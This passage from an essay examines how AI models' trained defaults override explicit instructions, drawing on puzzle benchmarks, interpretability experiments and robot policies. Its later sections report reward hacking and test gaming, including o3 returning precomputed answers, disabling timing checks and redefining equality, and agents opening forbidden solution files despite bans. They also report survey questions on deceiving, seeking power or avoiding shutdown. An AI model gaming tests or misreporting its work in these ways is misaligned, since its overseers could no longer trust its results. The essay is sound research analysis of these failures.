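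Jang and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on the altered AIME problems but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the originals. The limit helps only with problems that have become easier, and a user who could already identify those would have little need for the model. The researchers got better results by telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the problem as written. The best of three versions of this message raised accuracy on the altered problems to 42.7% and did not reduce it on the originals.

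In the same study, more reasoning helped o4-mini, which improved on the altered MATH500 problems from 26.5 ± 5.2% with low reasoning effort to 38.5 ± 6.1% with high effort. Overall, however, it did worse than the OpenAI model without long reasoning that Jang and colleagues chose for comparison.

Some of the reference answers are wrong, which adds further uncertainty. One altered problem asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2. The reference gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. For another, the reference gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9. An arrangement that follows the same rules gives a smaller one:

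(1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84

These are two of only six mathematical examples in the paper. The scoring required an exact match, so it would have marked a correct answer to either problem as an error. That could lower careful models' scores the most, but it can't explain the losses on the puzzles.

The accuracy figures also don't separate returns to the original answer from other errors. Jang and colleagues have the original answers, so they could calculate a residual default rate, which would show more directly how many errors were overrides.

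### The contest tasks with more reasoning

Later in 2025, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the contest tasks, varying how long each model reasoned. Performance mostly stayed level or improved with more reasoning. All three models got better at Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, o4-mini and o3 improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once it used extended reasoning, then held steady as the reasoning grew longer. The contest data had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of these items.

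Gema and colleagues got a different result when they disguised easy questions as famous paradoxes. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that among 23 people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday. Their version describes a room of n people with that chance of a shared birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 got worse at such questions the longer they reasoned. The models often began their reasoning by naming the paradox, then tried to apply its solution.

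When Gema and colleagues added unrelated mathematical puzzles to these prompts, accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for o3. Accuracy should have fallen if long or cluttered prompts had caused the errors. They infer that the puzzles made the paradox harder to recognise, and that the model therefore answered the question as written.

The contrast with Memo Trap may arise because a model told to end a quote with "heavy" can check its draft against that requirement before answering. The question about rooms contains no such requirement, only an easy task in a familiar setting. Earlier results are also mixed. Thinking raised most scores on Inverse IFEval but lowered them for questions with no correct option, and the o1 preview model in the follow-up to *Embers of Autoregression* still decoded improbable text less accurately than probable text.

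### Soccer with inverted rules

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) alters a simple game rather than a famous problem. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. In the ordinary version, each hit scores a point. In altered versions, a miss scores, the lowest score wins, or the teams shoot a net into a ball. Each of 14 models answered 100 questions under each set of rules.

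The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, scored 100% under every set of rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study lists among the models without reasoning, did too, so the perfect scores don't show that reasoning was necessary. All three models were about a year old when the study appeared in May 2026.

The weakest model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 81% under the ordinary rules and 48% when misses counted. Overrides may explain part of this drop. Hits and misses are equally likely in the commentaries, so the two teams tie in 252 of every 1,024 games, or about 25%. Reversing the scoring doesn't change a tie, so a model that counted perfectly but ignored the new rule would still score about 25%. Gemma scored higher than that, so it must have applied the new rule at least some of the time.

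Most models scored lower when the prompt included three solved examples. DeepSeek R1, for instance, scored 88% when misses counted. But Albright and colleagues drew these questions from the half that models had found hardest without examples, so the drop combines the effect of the examples with that of harder questions.

These games probably test overrides less severely than ReasoningTrap does. The prompt calls the game "absurd soccer" and states every rule, so the model has warning that something is unusual. The answer also takes only a little counting, and there is no well-known solution that the model might give instead.

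### Riddles without the trick

Tests of newer models on altered riddles still find large failures. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares how models perform on riddles that call for an inventive answer and on versions with no trick, where the plain answer is correct. The table shows results for five of its seven models, with 95% confidence intervals for the versions without a trick.

| Model | Riddles with a trick | Versions without a trick |
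|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% (84.8–94.9) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% (47.9–73.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% (34.9–62.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% (30.5–57.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% (19.5–43.3) |

Six of the seven models often gave inventive answers when no trick was present. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the real riddles and worst on the plain versions. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did worst on the real riddles but second best on the plain versions. This resembles the earlier Memo Trap result, in which a stronger model was also more likely to give the familiar answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on both, so it doesn't fit this pattern.

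### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

An instruction that works on the first try may fail on the fifth. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people can answer easily, arranged in 136 families of four similar questions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the estimated chance that four attempts would all succeed is

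C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or a third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions to get the family's score. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 would therefore have a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family but a consistency score of only 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Consistently right, highest effort tested | Consistently right, low effort |
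|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% for consistency. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap comes mostly from a few questions that it failed nearly every time. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have gotten all 16 attempts right in about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%.

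Most of the errors were unrelated to defaults. Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading images. In 8%, the tested model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Those cases make up less than 1% of all answers, but that figure isn't an override rate, because most of the questions have no well-known version. No human annotators validated the labels, though a second AI judge assigned the same main cause in 84% of cases.

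Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Lowering reasoning effort from high to low reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Almost a third of the first group tests instructions that require a model to suppress its usual output. The rest tests skills such as sorting and arithmetic, so fewer overrides may account for only part of the improvement.

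Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had got wrong, so the scores don't estimate failure rates in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person tried a question once and never saw its three variants, so the scores can't be compared directly with human consistency either.

### What follows about size and reasoning

The clearest evidence about the effect of model size comes from 2022 and 2023, when researchers could compare models of known size from the same family. Larger models were worse at changing the end of a saying but better at following swapped labels, and some trends reversed as the models grew, so performance neither consistently improves nor consistently worsens with size. Newer comparisons are between commercial products that differ in much more than size, and the higher-tier model does not always do better.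 In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon was more consistent than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon.

The best comparisons of reasoning's effect test one model with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning greatly hurt Qwen3-235B on ReasoningTrap, did not hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same puzzles, and greatly helped Gemini 4 Carbon on newer text tasks. Because the tasks changed along with the models, these results don't establish that training had solved the problem by late 2026. Running ReasoningTrap's puzzles on current models, with reasoning set low and high, would separate the effect of newer models from the effect of different tasks.

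The rabbit puzzle suggests why further reasoning can help or hurt. The model already had the right reading, but used extra steps to replace "permanently" with "temporarily". It could have used those steps to check its answer against the question instead.

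## Inside the model: an instruction that is represented but does not win

When MAI Image 2.5 draws a watch at 10:10 after a request for 2:35, the network may never have represented the requested time in a usable form, or the default may have overridden it. Developers can try to strengthen a representation that already exists, but they need further training to create a missing one. Outputs rarely show which case occurred, apart from an occasional clue such as the requested time printed in a date window. Researchers therefore have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token or image patch.

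### Apple or Google

An early experiment of this kind tested a remembered fact against a statement in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave the small language model GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could finish with the fact (Apple) or with the word in the prompt (Google). GPT-2 favoured the word in the prompt in 96% of 10,000 such prompts, although it completed all of the facts correctly without the redefinition.

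To see how this happened, the researchers used the logit lens. After a language model's last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list of numbers for a token into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix after an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest at that point. Its results can be misleading, especially in the first few layers, where the numbers may not yet be in a form the matrix can convert properly.

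In the early layers, "Apple" scored highest at the position of the word "iPhone", and "Google" scored highest at its own position in the prompt. Later layers moved both to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next token. Both scores then rose together, from below 1 to about 15. Google's lead appeared after the fifth of the 12 layers and kept growing. Apple still had a high score at the end, so the model had not discarded the losing answer.

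Most of the lead "Google" had over "Apple" came from attention, the operation that lets one position in the text draw on earlier ones. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The most active heads all drew on the word "Google", even those that favored "Apple", which worked mainly by lowering the score for "Google". Ortu and colleagues then multiplied only a few attention values, which made the recalled fact much stronger. This is a causal intervention, in which researchers alter something inside the network and see whether the output changes. It gives better evidence than the logit lens, which only lets researchers read the network's internal values without changing them.

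These cases are the reverse of an override, because the output usually followed the prompt. Copying a recent word is also much easier than following most instructions. But the experiment showed that a model can represent two competing answers at once, and that its output can depend on their relative strength. A larger model, Pythia-6.9B, gave similar results.

### Counting in multiples of ten

The default overrides the instruction more often in the Llama 3 study by Zhang and colleagues, whose model wrote "infield" for "infidel". They tested the eight-billion-parameter version on simple ciphers, acronyms and counting how many times a letter appeared in a row. Row lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 100 letters. The model did well when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten, but it scored 0% on most other lengths, and most numbers never appeared in its answers.

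To find the default inside the network, the researchers first measured it by giving the model a cipher prompt without the encoded text and telling it to guess the answer, so its scores for different words reflected only its prior. They then gave it the real questions, applied the logit lens at each of the 32 layers, and checked whether the words ranked in an order similar to the prior. Most layers matched the prior significantly on either all the questions or none.

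Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the prior might be separable from the model's knowledge of the correct answer. The pattern is weak evidence for that, because a layer that doesn't follow the prior may not contain the correct answer either. Statistical significance is also easy to reach here, because with 10,000 words to rank, a correlation of only 0.02 would be significant.

Changing the prompt or the model told them more:

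| Version of Llama 3 | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Prompt adds "do not rely on your prior knowledge" | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Whole model fine-tuned | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Best single layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence contains no information about the answer, yet accuracy on counting and acronyms rose about fourfold, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it was getting wrong. The gain on ciphers was small enough to be chance. It is less clear that the sentence worked by weakening the prior, since any request for care might have helped. A neutral sentence such as "check your answer" would be a useful comparison.

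### Why the test answers had to be new

Fine-tuning raised accuracy further, but training can teach a model new abilities. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues used no test answers that had been answers in training.

If the training set had included rows of 43 letters labelled "43", the model could have learned to attach that label to any feature those rows shared, even if it had no prior notion that they contained 43 letters. A correct "43" in the test would then not be evidence of what the model knew before this training. If "43" never appears as a training answer, the model must have learned the link between the row and the number elsewhere, most likely in pretraining.

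This precaution changed the results for probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, in this case the correct answer, from the activations of a fixed network. The probes were accurate when the researchers split the examples at random. When the test answers were new, accuracy fell to 0%, probably because the probes had learned only that those answers were wrong. The high scores therefore came largely from what the probes had learned in training. But the low scores don't show that Llama 3 lacked the information, since a probe trained this way might fail even if the information were there.

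Even though the test answers were new, Llama 3 could still have learned the shift cipher's simple rule from the 2,000 to 8,000 training examples, which it saw 50 times each. Zhang and colleagues therefore included two tasks in which every correct answer is rare, so the prior doesn't strongly favour any of them: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a letter a given number of times. Fine-tuning helped much less on these tasks, which supports the idea that it mainly removed the influence of the prior, although multiplication may simply be harder to learn than a cipher. After fine-tuning, counting accuracy no longer jumped at multiples of ten and instead fell gradually as the rows got longer.

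The researchers also tried to weaken the prior in Llama 3 without training, by editing a single direction in the activations. One edit came from earlier work on whether a model relies on its memory or on the prompt. The other removed a direction associated with common tokens. Neither helped reliably, and accuracy on acronyms was only 3.9% with the first and 6.7% with the second.

### A peacock with three legs

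A vision-language model that sees a picture of a peacock edited to have three legs may report that it has two. Either the model can't count the legs, or it can but answers from what it knows about peacocks. To test which explanation is right, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, added demonstrations to the prompt. These were other pictures with the same question and the correct answers, such as a dog with five legs and a parrot with two. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count, so if they fix the error, the model probably had the skill already.

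The main test had 1,160 pictures and five kinds of question: the number of legs on an animal, the colour of an animal, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. The usual answer was correct for 650 pictures (the prior-consistent cases) and wrong for the other 510 (the prior-conflicting cases). The demonstrations contained each possible answer about equally often.

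With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved by 27.2 percentage points on the prior-conflicting cases and by 2.9 points on the prior-consistent ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the first group and lost 1.6 on the second. If the demonstrations had only taught the models how to format an answer, the models should have improved on both groups.

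The prior-consistent cases had less room for improvement, but this doesn't explain the difference. On colours, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on the conflicting pictures, which removed 89% of its errors, but fell slightly on the consistent ones, from 91.7% to 87.9%.

The 27.2-point figure may be somewhat high. The average of the five task results, weighted by the number of pictures, is about 23 points. The largest gain, 39.8 points, was on direction, where every conflicting picture showed an object facing up or down and no consistent picture did. Demonstrations could have helped there just by making "up" and "down" seem like plausible answers. The average gain on the other four tasks is about 19 points, still far more than the gain on consistent cases.

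### What the demonstrations changed

A series of controls on leg counting shows which parts of the demonstrations mattered. These results are for the 32-billion-parameter model and cover both kinds of picture:

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 32.1% |
| 16 demonstrations of counting legs | 54.4% |
| 16 demonstrations of counting flat shapes | 43.5% |
| 16 demonstrations of naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
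| 16 demonstrations of counting legs, with blank pictures | 28.4% |
| The question alone, with parts of the picture linked to the usual answer hidden | 46.3% |
| The question alone, with the same amount hidden at random | 28.2% |

Lengthening the prompt with blank pictures made the model perform slightly worse, so length alone did not explain the gain. Demonstrations with flat shapes contained no animals but still produced about half of the full gain, so the demonstrations did not work only by cueing the model for strange animals.

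The examples may, however, have clarified the question. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be about peacocks in general, and examples of counting suggest that the user wants to know what is in the picture. If so, some of the original errors were misunderstandings rather than overrides. The colour questions are less ambiguous because they ask about "the animal in this image", and the largest model still gained 18.9 points on them when the colour was unusual.

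Wang and colleagues also looked for changes in attention. They used the logit lens and a related tool to label the image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides a picture. Some tokens were linked to the animal's identity ("peacock") and others to the visible evidence ("leg"). After 16 demonstrations, the models attended less to the identity tokens and more to the evidence tokens.

To test whether this shift was a side effect, the researchers hid the identity tokens and gave the model no demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas hiding random tokens lowered it. Gemma-4 31B, from a different model family, improved from 40.9% to 58.8% in the same test. These gains are good evidence that information about the kind of animal was causing errors.

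Stating the default in the prompt affected accuracy much less than the demonstrations did. Adding a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9% without demonstrations and from 53.7% to 51.0% with them.

### When the skill is weak

Demonstrations helped less when the model had to count four or five legs than when it had to count fewer. On 450 pictures containing 8 to 16 plain shapes, they made no consistent difference, and accuracy fell for some totals, including 10 and 15. Plain shapes don't suggest a usual number, so the model apparently struggled with counting itself. A few demonstrations could bring out a skill the model already had but did not reliably improve a weak one.

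The test is easier to interpret when demonstrations help. If they don't, the model may lack the skill, or it may be bad at learning from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tested how much models learn from demonstrations by shuffling the answers in 32 demonstrations of simple tasks. The largest model's accuracy dropped from 81.1% to 57.5%, but the two-billion-parameter model's barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The small model apparently learned very little from the examples, so their failure to help it would be weak evidence that it lacks a skill.

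Models can also describe an image correctly but fail to use that description when they answer. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the colour of "the car" in pictures with several cars. The models often listed all the cars but then gave a single colour.

### Two signals in a robot policy

The clearest case of a conflict between an explicit instruction and a trained habit comes from robots. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which are robot policies that predict both the next few video frames and the robot's movements. On LIBERO-CF, which tests new tasks in familiar scenes, a world action model called OpenWAM completed only 5.1% of the requested tasks and carried out the original training task 80.9% of the time.

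The researchers first trained a version of OpenWAM that followed instructions better, to compare with the original. They used counterfactual demonstrations, which are recordings that begin with the same scene but have different instructions. In one recording, for example, the robot picks up a red cup, and in another it picks up the green cup beside it. The camera image alone is then not enough to predict the movement. In a separate simulator, success on new scenes rose from 11.05% to 47.76%.

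They then trained probes to predict, from the activations at each image patch, whether the patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. Each image appeared with at least two instructions that named different objects, so a probe relying on the image alone would score 50%. Across all layers, the probes averaged 51.5% for the original policy and 77.5% for the one trained on counterfactual demonstrations.

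The linear probes scored only 51.5%, but they could miss a signal of the instruction that was small compared with everything else in the activations. A linear probe can only add up the activations with fixed weights, and a single probe had to work for every scene. The researchers found such a signal by subtraction.

### Isolating the instruction

Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the policy reaches for B regardless of the instruction because it did so in training. Ji and colleagues propose that the activations at each object are a sum of up to three parts: the object's appearance, v; a prior tag, P, on the object the policy favours; and an instruction tag, I, on the object the user names.

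| Instruction | Activations at A | Activations at B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | v(A) + I | v(B) + P |
| Pick up B | v(A) | v(B) + P + I |

For each instruction, subtract the activations at B from those at A:

D₁ = v(A) − v(B) − P + I

D₂ = v(A) − v(B) − P − I

Everything except I is the same in both lines, so half the difference between them isolates the instruction tag:

I = (D₁ − D₂) / 2

Half their sum gives the rest:

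U = (D₁ + D₂) / 2 = v(A) − v(B) − P

No such subtraction can isolate P, because B keeps both the prior tag and its appearance under either instruction, so the two always occur together.

For example, suppose each activation is a single number instead of thousands, with v(A) = 5, v(B) = 3, P = 4 and I = 1. Then D₁ = −1 and D₂ = −3, from which the experimenter calculates I = 1 and U = −2. But U would also be −2 if the two objects had the same appearance value and P were 2. The experimenter can recover I in both cases but can't tell how much of U comes from the policy's habit and how much from the objects' appearance.

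The subtraction is exact, but treating the activations as a simple sum of appearance and tags is an assumption. Under that assumption, the instruction registered in this policy, but only weakly. At layer 8 of OpenWAM, in scenes the researchers had kept out of their later training, the average instruction component had a length of 3.4, compared with 26.1 for U. An instruction can therefore register more or less strongly, much as a likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule can be larger or smaller.

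### Strengthening it without training

If the robot fails to follow an instruction because the instruction's signal is weak, strengthening that signal should change what the robot does. In 132 scenes, Ji and colleagues multiplied the instruction component by 32 and added it to the activations at the requested object, without changing the policy's parameters. The robot completed the requested task in 70 scenes (53.0%), up from 5 (3.8%). The gripper reached the requested object in 80% of scenes, up from 7%.

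In a second experiment, the researchers used U to shift the prior from the usual object to the requested one, and success rose to 50.8%. The first method, like guidance in image generators, amplifies the difference an instruction makes, but it does so inside the network and at only one object.

Both edits pointed out the right object as well as changing the strength of a signal, because the software used exact object outlines from the simulator to decide where to apply them each time the robot replanned. The results show that the policy can act on such a signal and often has the skill to finish the task, but not that its own, weaker signal was enough to find the object. Adding a random pattern of the same size in the same place would help separate the effect of marking the object from the effect of strengthening the signal.

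A factor of 32 may also push the activations well outside their range in training, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. And because U includes the difference in appearance between the two objects, the second edit may have worked partly by making the network's representation of the requested object resemble that of the usual one. Each scene was tested only once, so the small difference between 53.0% and 50.8% means little.

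### Training the policy to mark the right object

The researchers also strengthened the instruction through training that required no new recordings of movements. A linear readout at each of three layers had to mark the part of the picture that contained the instructed object. The extra data consisted of pictures paired with alternative instructions and outlines of the correct objects. The policy also continued to train on its usual recordings, and the researchers removed the readouts before testing.

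| Policy | Requested task, before | Requested task, after | Trained task instead, before | Trained task instead, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 80.9% | 11.4% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 60.5% | 12.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 48.1% | 28.9% |

OpenWAM's success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 94.0% to 89.2%, while the other two policies changed by less than one percentage point. The extra training used many of the scenes and instructions in the test, which made the test easier. But when the researchers trained OpenWAM without object labels from certain scenes, it still completed 49.6% of the requested tasks in those scenes.

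The method also worked on a physical robot. OpenWAM and LingBot-VA had learned only to press a red button, and neither succeeded in any of 10 trials when asked to press the green or blue one. With the added training on locating objects, both succeeded in all 10.

At layer 8, this training mostly strengthened the existing weak signal rather than creating a new one. The length of the average instruction component rose from 3.4 to 14.1, while its direction stayed nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. U shrank only slightly, from 26.1 to 22.9. In deeper layers, the old and new directions were less alike, with similarities between 0.38 and 0.70, so the model may also have learned something new there.

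### Information that comes too late

Finding an instruction in a network's activations with a probe does not prove that the network uses it, because later layers may not draw on that information. Ji and colleagues did find that robots succeeded more often on instructions with higher probe scores, but the test covered only 15 scenes and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

Attention was also a poor guide, since OpenWAM's attention to the words that distinguished one instruction from another had no detectable relation to success. After training on counterfactual demonstrations, the policy followed instructions much better, even though its attention to those words fell by about 21%. The shift in attention that Wang and colleagues found would therefore be weak evidence if they had not also tested the effect of hiding tokens.

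Timing also matters, because a model can receive an instruction at every step and still have the outcome settled after the first. Ji and colleagues replaced the signal from one instruction with the signal from another in Motus, a separate robot model that plans movements in 20 denoising steps. Replacing it in the first step alone moved the planned action 95% of the way to the other instruction's plan, while replacing it in all 19 later steps moved it only 13% of the way. These figures come from only four cases, and just six of the 87 sets of instructions they tried had any clear effect on Motus. But the results agree with the picture of the wolf and bat, where the early steps also settled the scene.

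### Running the same test on a clock

Only the robot study directly examines a habit overriding a plain instruction. In GPT-2, the conflict was between a fact and a statement, in Llama 3 between a common answer and a calculation, and in the vision-language models between an expectation and a picture. The failed edits in Llama 3 suggest that what worked in OpenWAM may not work elsewhere.

None of these experiments examined an image generator, but the subtraction could be adapted to one with public weights, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, which often draws clocks at 10:10 when asked for other times. A researcher could start from the same noise with two prompts that differ only in the time, 2:35 and 10:10, and compare the activations in the early steps. If the activations hardly differed, the model would not have encoded the requested time. If they differed clearly, the researcher could amplify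 the difference and check whether the clock's hands then showed 2:35.

If the hands moved to 2:35, that would suggest that the model had represented the request but its learned preference for 10:10 had overridden it. If they moved to some other wrong time, the model would have detected that the prompt asked for something other than 10:10 but been unable to turn "2:35" into the right angles, and a stronger signal would not help.

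## What overrides imply for giving goals to capable systems

A watch at the wrong time costs the user one picture. The same kind of failure matters more in an agent that works through long tasks, because people tell agents what to achieve much as they tell an image generator what to draw. Four premises lead from overrides to a general concern about such systems:

1. People give capable systems their goals largely in words.
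2. A system's behaviour depends on those words together with the regularities it learned in training.
3. When the two conflict, the regularity can win even though the system understood the words.
4. Explicit instructions matter most in unusual cases, where the regularities point elsewhere.

If all four premises hold, a system may not pursue a goal even when the goal is stated correctly and the system understands it. This can be true of systems that comply nearly every time, so its importance depends largely on how often the third premise holds for behaviour that matters.

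### The same words after different training

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour before any user types a request, so one could argue that training gives a system its goals, that the prompt only points it at a task, and that the first premise therefore overstates the role of words. But developers train one general model for a great many tasks, most of which arrive as text. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning work in which a user gives an agent an objective and a metric, and the agent, without being retrained for that objective, runs experiments on its own until its time is up.

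The second premise is also true of people. An employee told to tidy a storeroom does most of the job by habit, and nobody finds that alarming. But a model's habits come partly from a large body of text that no one chose sentence by sentence, and changing that text can change how the model responds to the same prompt.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. All four then answered 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned action and one that would help a system deceive people, gain power or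 avoid being shut down. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

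A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45% shows almost no preference. A rate of 9% shows a clear preference for the aligned action, and here the learned regularity favours good behaviour. Part of the fall from 45% to 9% reflects direct preparation, because Tice and colleagues had generated about 2,800 documents on the situation in each question of the first group. They generated none for the second group, where the rate still fell from 40% to 6%.

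The difference remained after post-training. Both models received identical fine-tuning and a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the first group of questions, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. However, the effects of early training don't always persist in this way. The model with added examples of bad behaviour ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one.

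This strongly supports the second premise but is only loosely related to overrides. The questions mostly measure the model's default behaviour, since the only instruction favouring the aligned action was a very general system prompt. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying one out, and a model could choose an option without being inclined to act on it.

### Goal misgeneralization and specification gaming

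A system can also miss its intended goal through goal misgeneralization, in which the developers reward the right thing but the system learns something else that earned the same reward in training. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping skillfully over obstacles.

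The CoinRun agent learned a shortcut of the kind that Geirhos and colleagues describe, because nothing in training distinguished "reach the coin" from "reach the end". But the agent took no instructions, so it had none to override. The robots that repeated their trained task when the user named a different one arguably show both a learned shortcut and an overridden instruction.

In specification gaming, the stated objective itself is faulty and the system satisfies it literally. An agent rewarded for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected them by circling through the same targets and never finished the race. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the closely related term "reward hacking" for models that converge in training on unintended solutions with a high reward.

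An action counts as an override only if the instruction was correct, so one sentence in the prompt can change how the action should be classified. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a program pass some tests and copies the answer from a file it finds. If the prompt mentioned only the tests, the agent gamed a loose specification. If the prompt also said not to open that file, and the agent could have solved the task without it, the same action may be an override.

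### Agents told not to cheat

The obvious objection to basing the third premise on image generators is that the way they draw clock hands doesn't show that they are pursuing a goal. A system pursuing a goal changes its behaviour with the circumstances and keeps reaching the same result. Agents that cheat on tests come much closer to this.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, describes several cases in which OpenAI's o3 tried to get a high score without doing the work. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring program had already computed. It also disabled the step needed to time the code properly. On another task, it redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

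METR then tried to stop the cheating by adding instructions to the prompt. On a task to speed up a training program, the researchers tested four instructions, running o3 20 times with each and counting how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that the scenario was still somewhat contrived.

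METR separately asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. A later replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found cheating in 10 of 10 runs. Clearer instructions didn't help there either, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced cheating to 3 of 10 runs.

These were small tests of a model that is now old. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran a larger one on newer agents. They took 89 programming tasks and placed a folder called "admin" where the agent could find it, containing the reference solution and the tests that would score its work. Software recorded every time the agent opened one of those files, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated. Apart from one added sentence or two, the prompt stayed the same:

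| Agent's model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | Don't access solution or test files | Don't read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

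The first column of figures is a default rate and the others are residual default rates, as in the clock experiment. For four of the five models, the general warning removed only about half of the cheating, while an exact ban removed nearly all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the forbidden files in 14 of 86 runs under the exact ban, and these runs are the best candidates for overrides in the table. Its rate was higher with a general warning (52 of 87 runs) than with no warning (41 of 86), but the difference could be chance.

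All these figures are lower bounds on cheating, because the software recorded only access to the planted files. The exact ban is also much easier to give in an experiment than in practice. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning more realistic, since a developer who doesn't know about a weakness can't name it.

In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, the shortcut was in the data. In one task, the agent had to predict a number for each record, and each record came from a source with its own fixed offset. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could score well by looking up each source's average instead of learning the general pattern. This method failed on a hidden test with new sources.

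Seven agents cheated in 60.2% of runs when the prompt asked only for a good public score. A rule against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources reduced this to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. For six of the seven agents, another model found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both original judges had classed as cheating.

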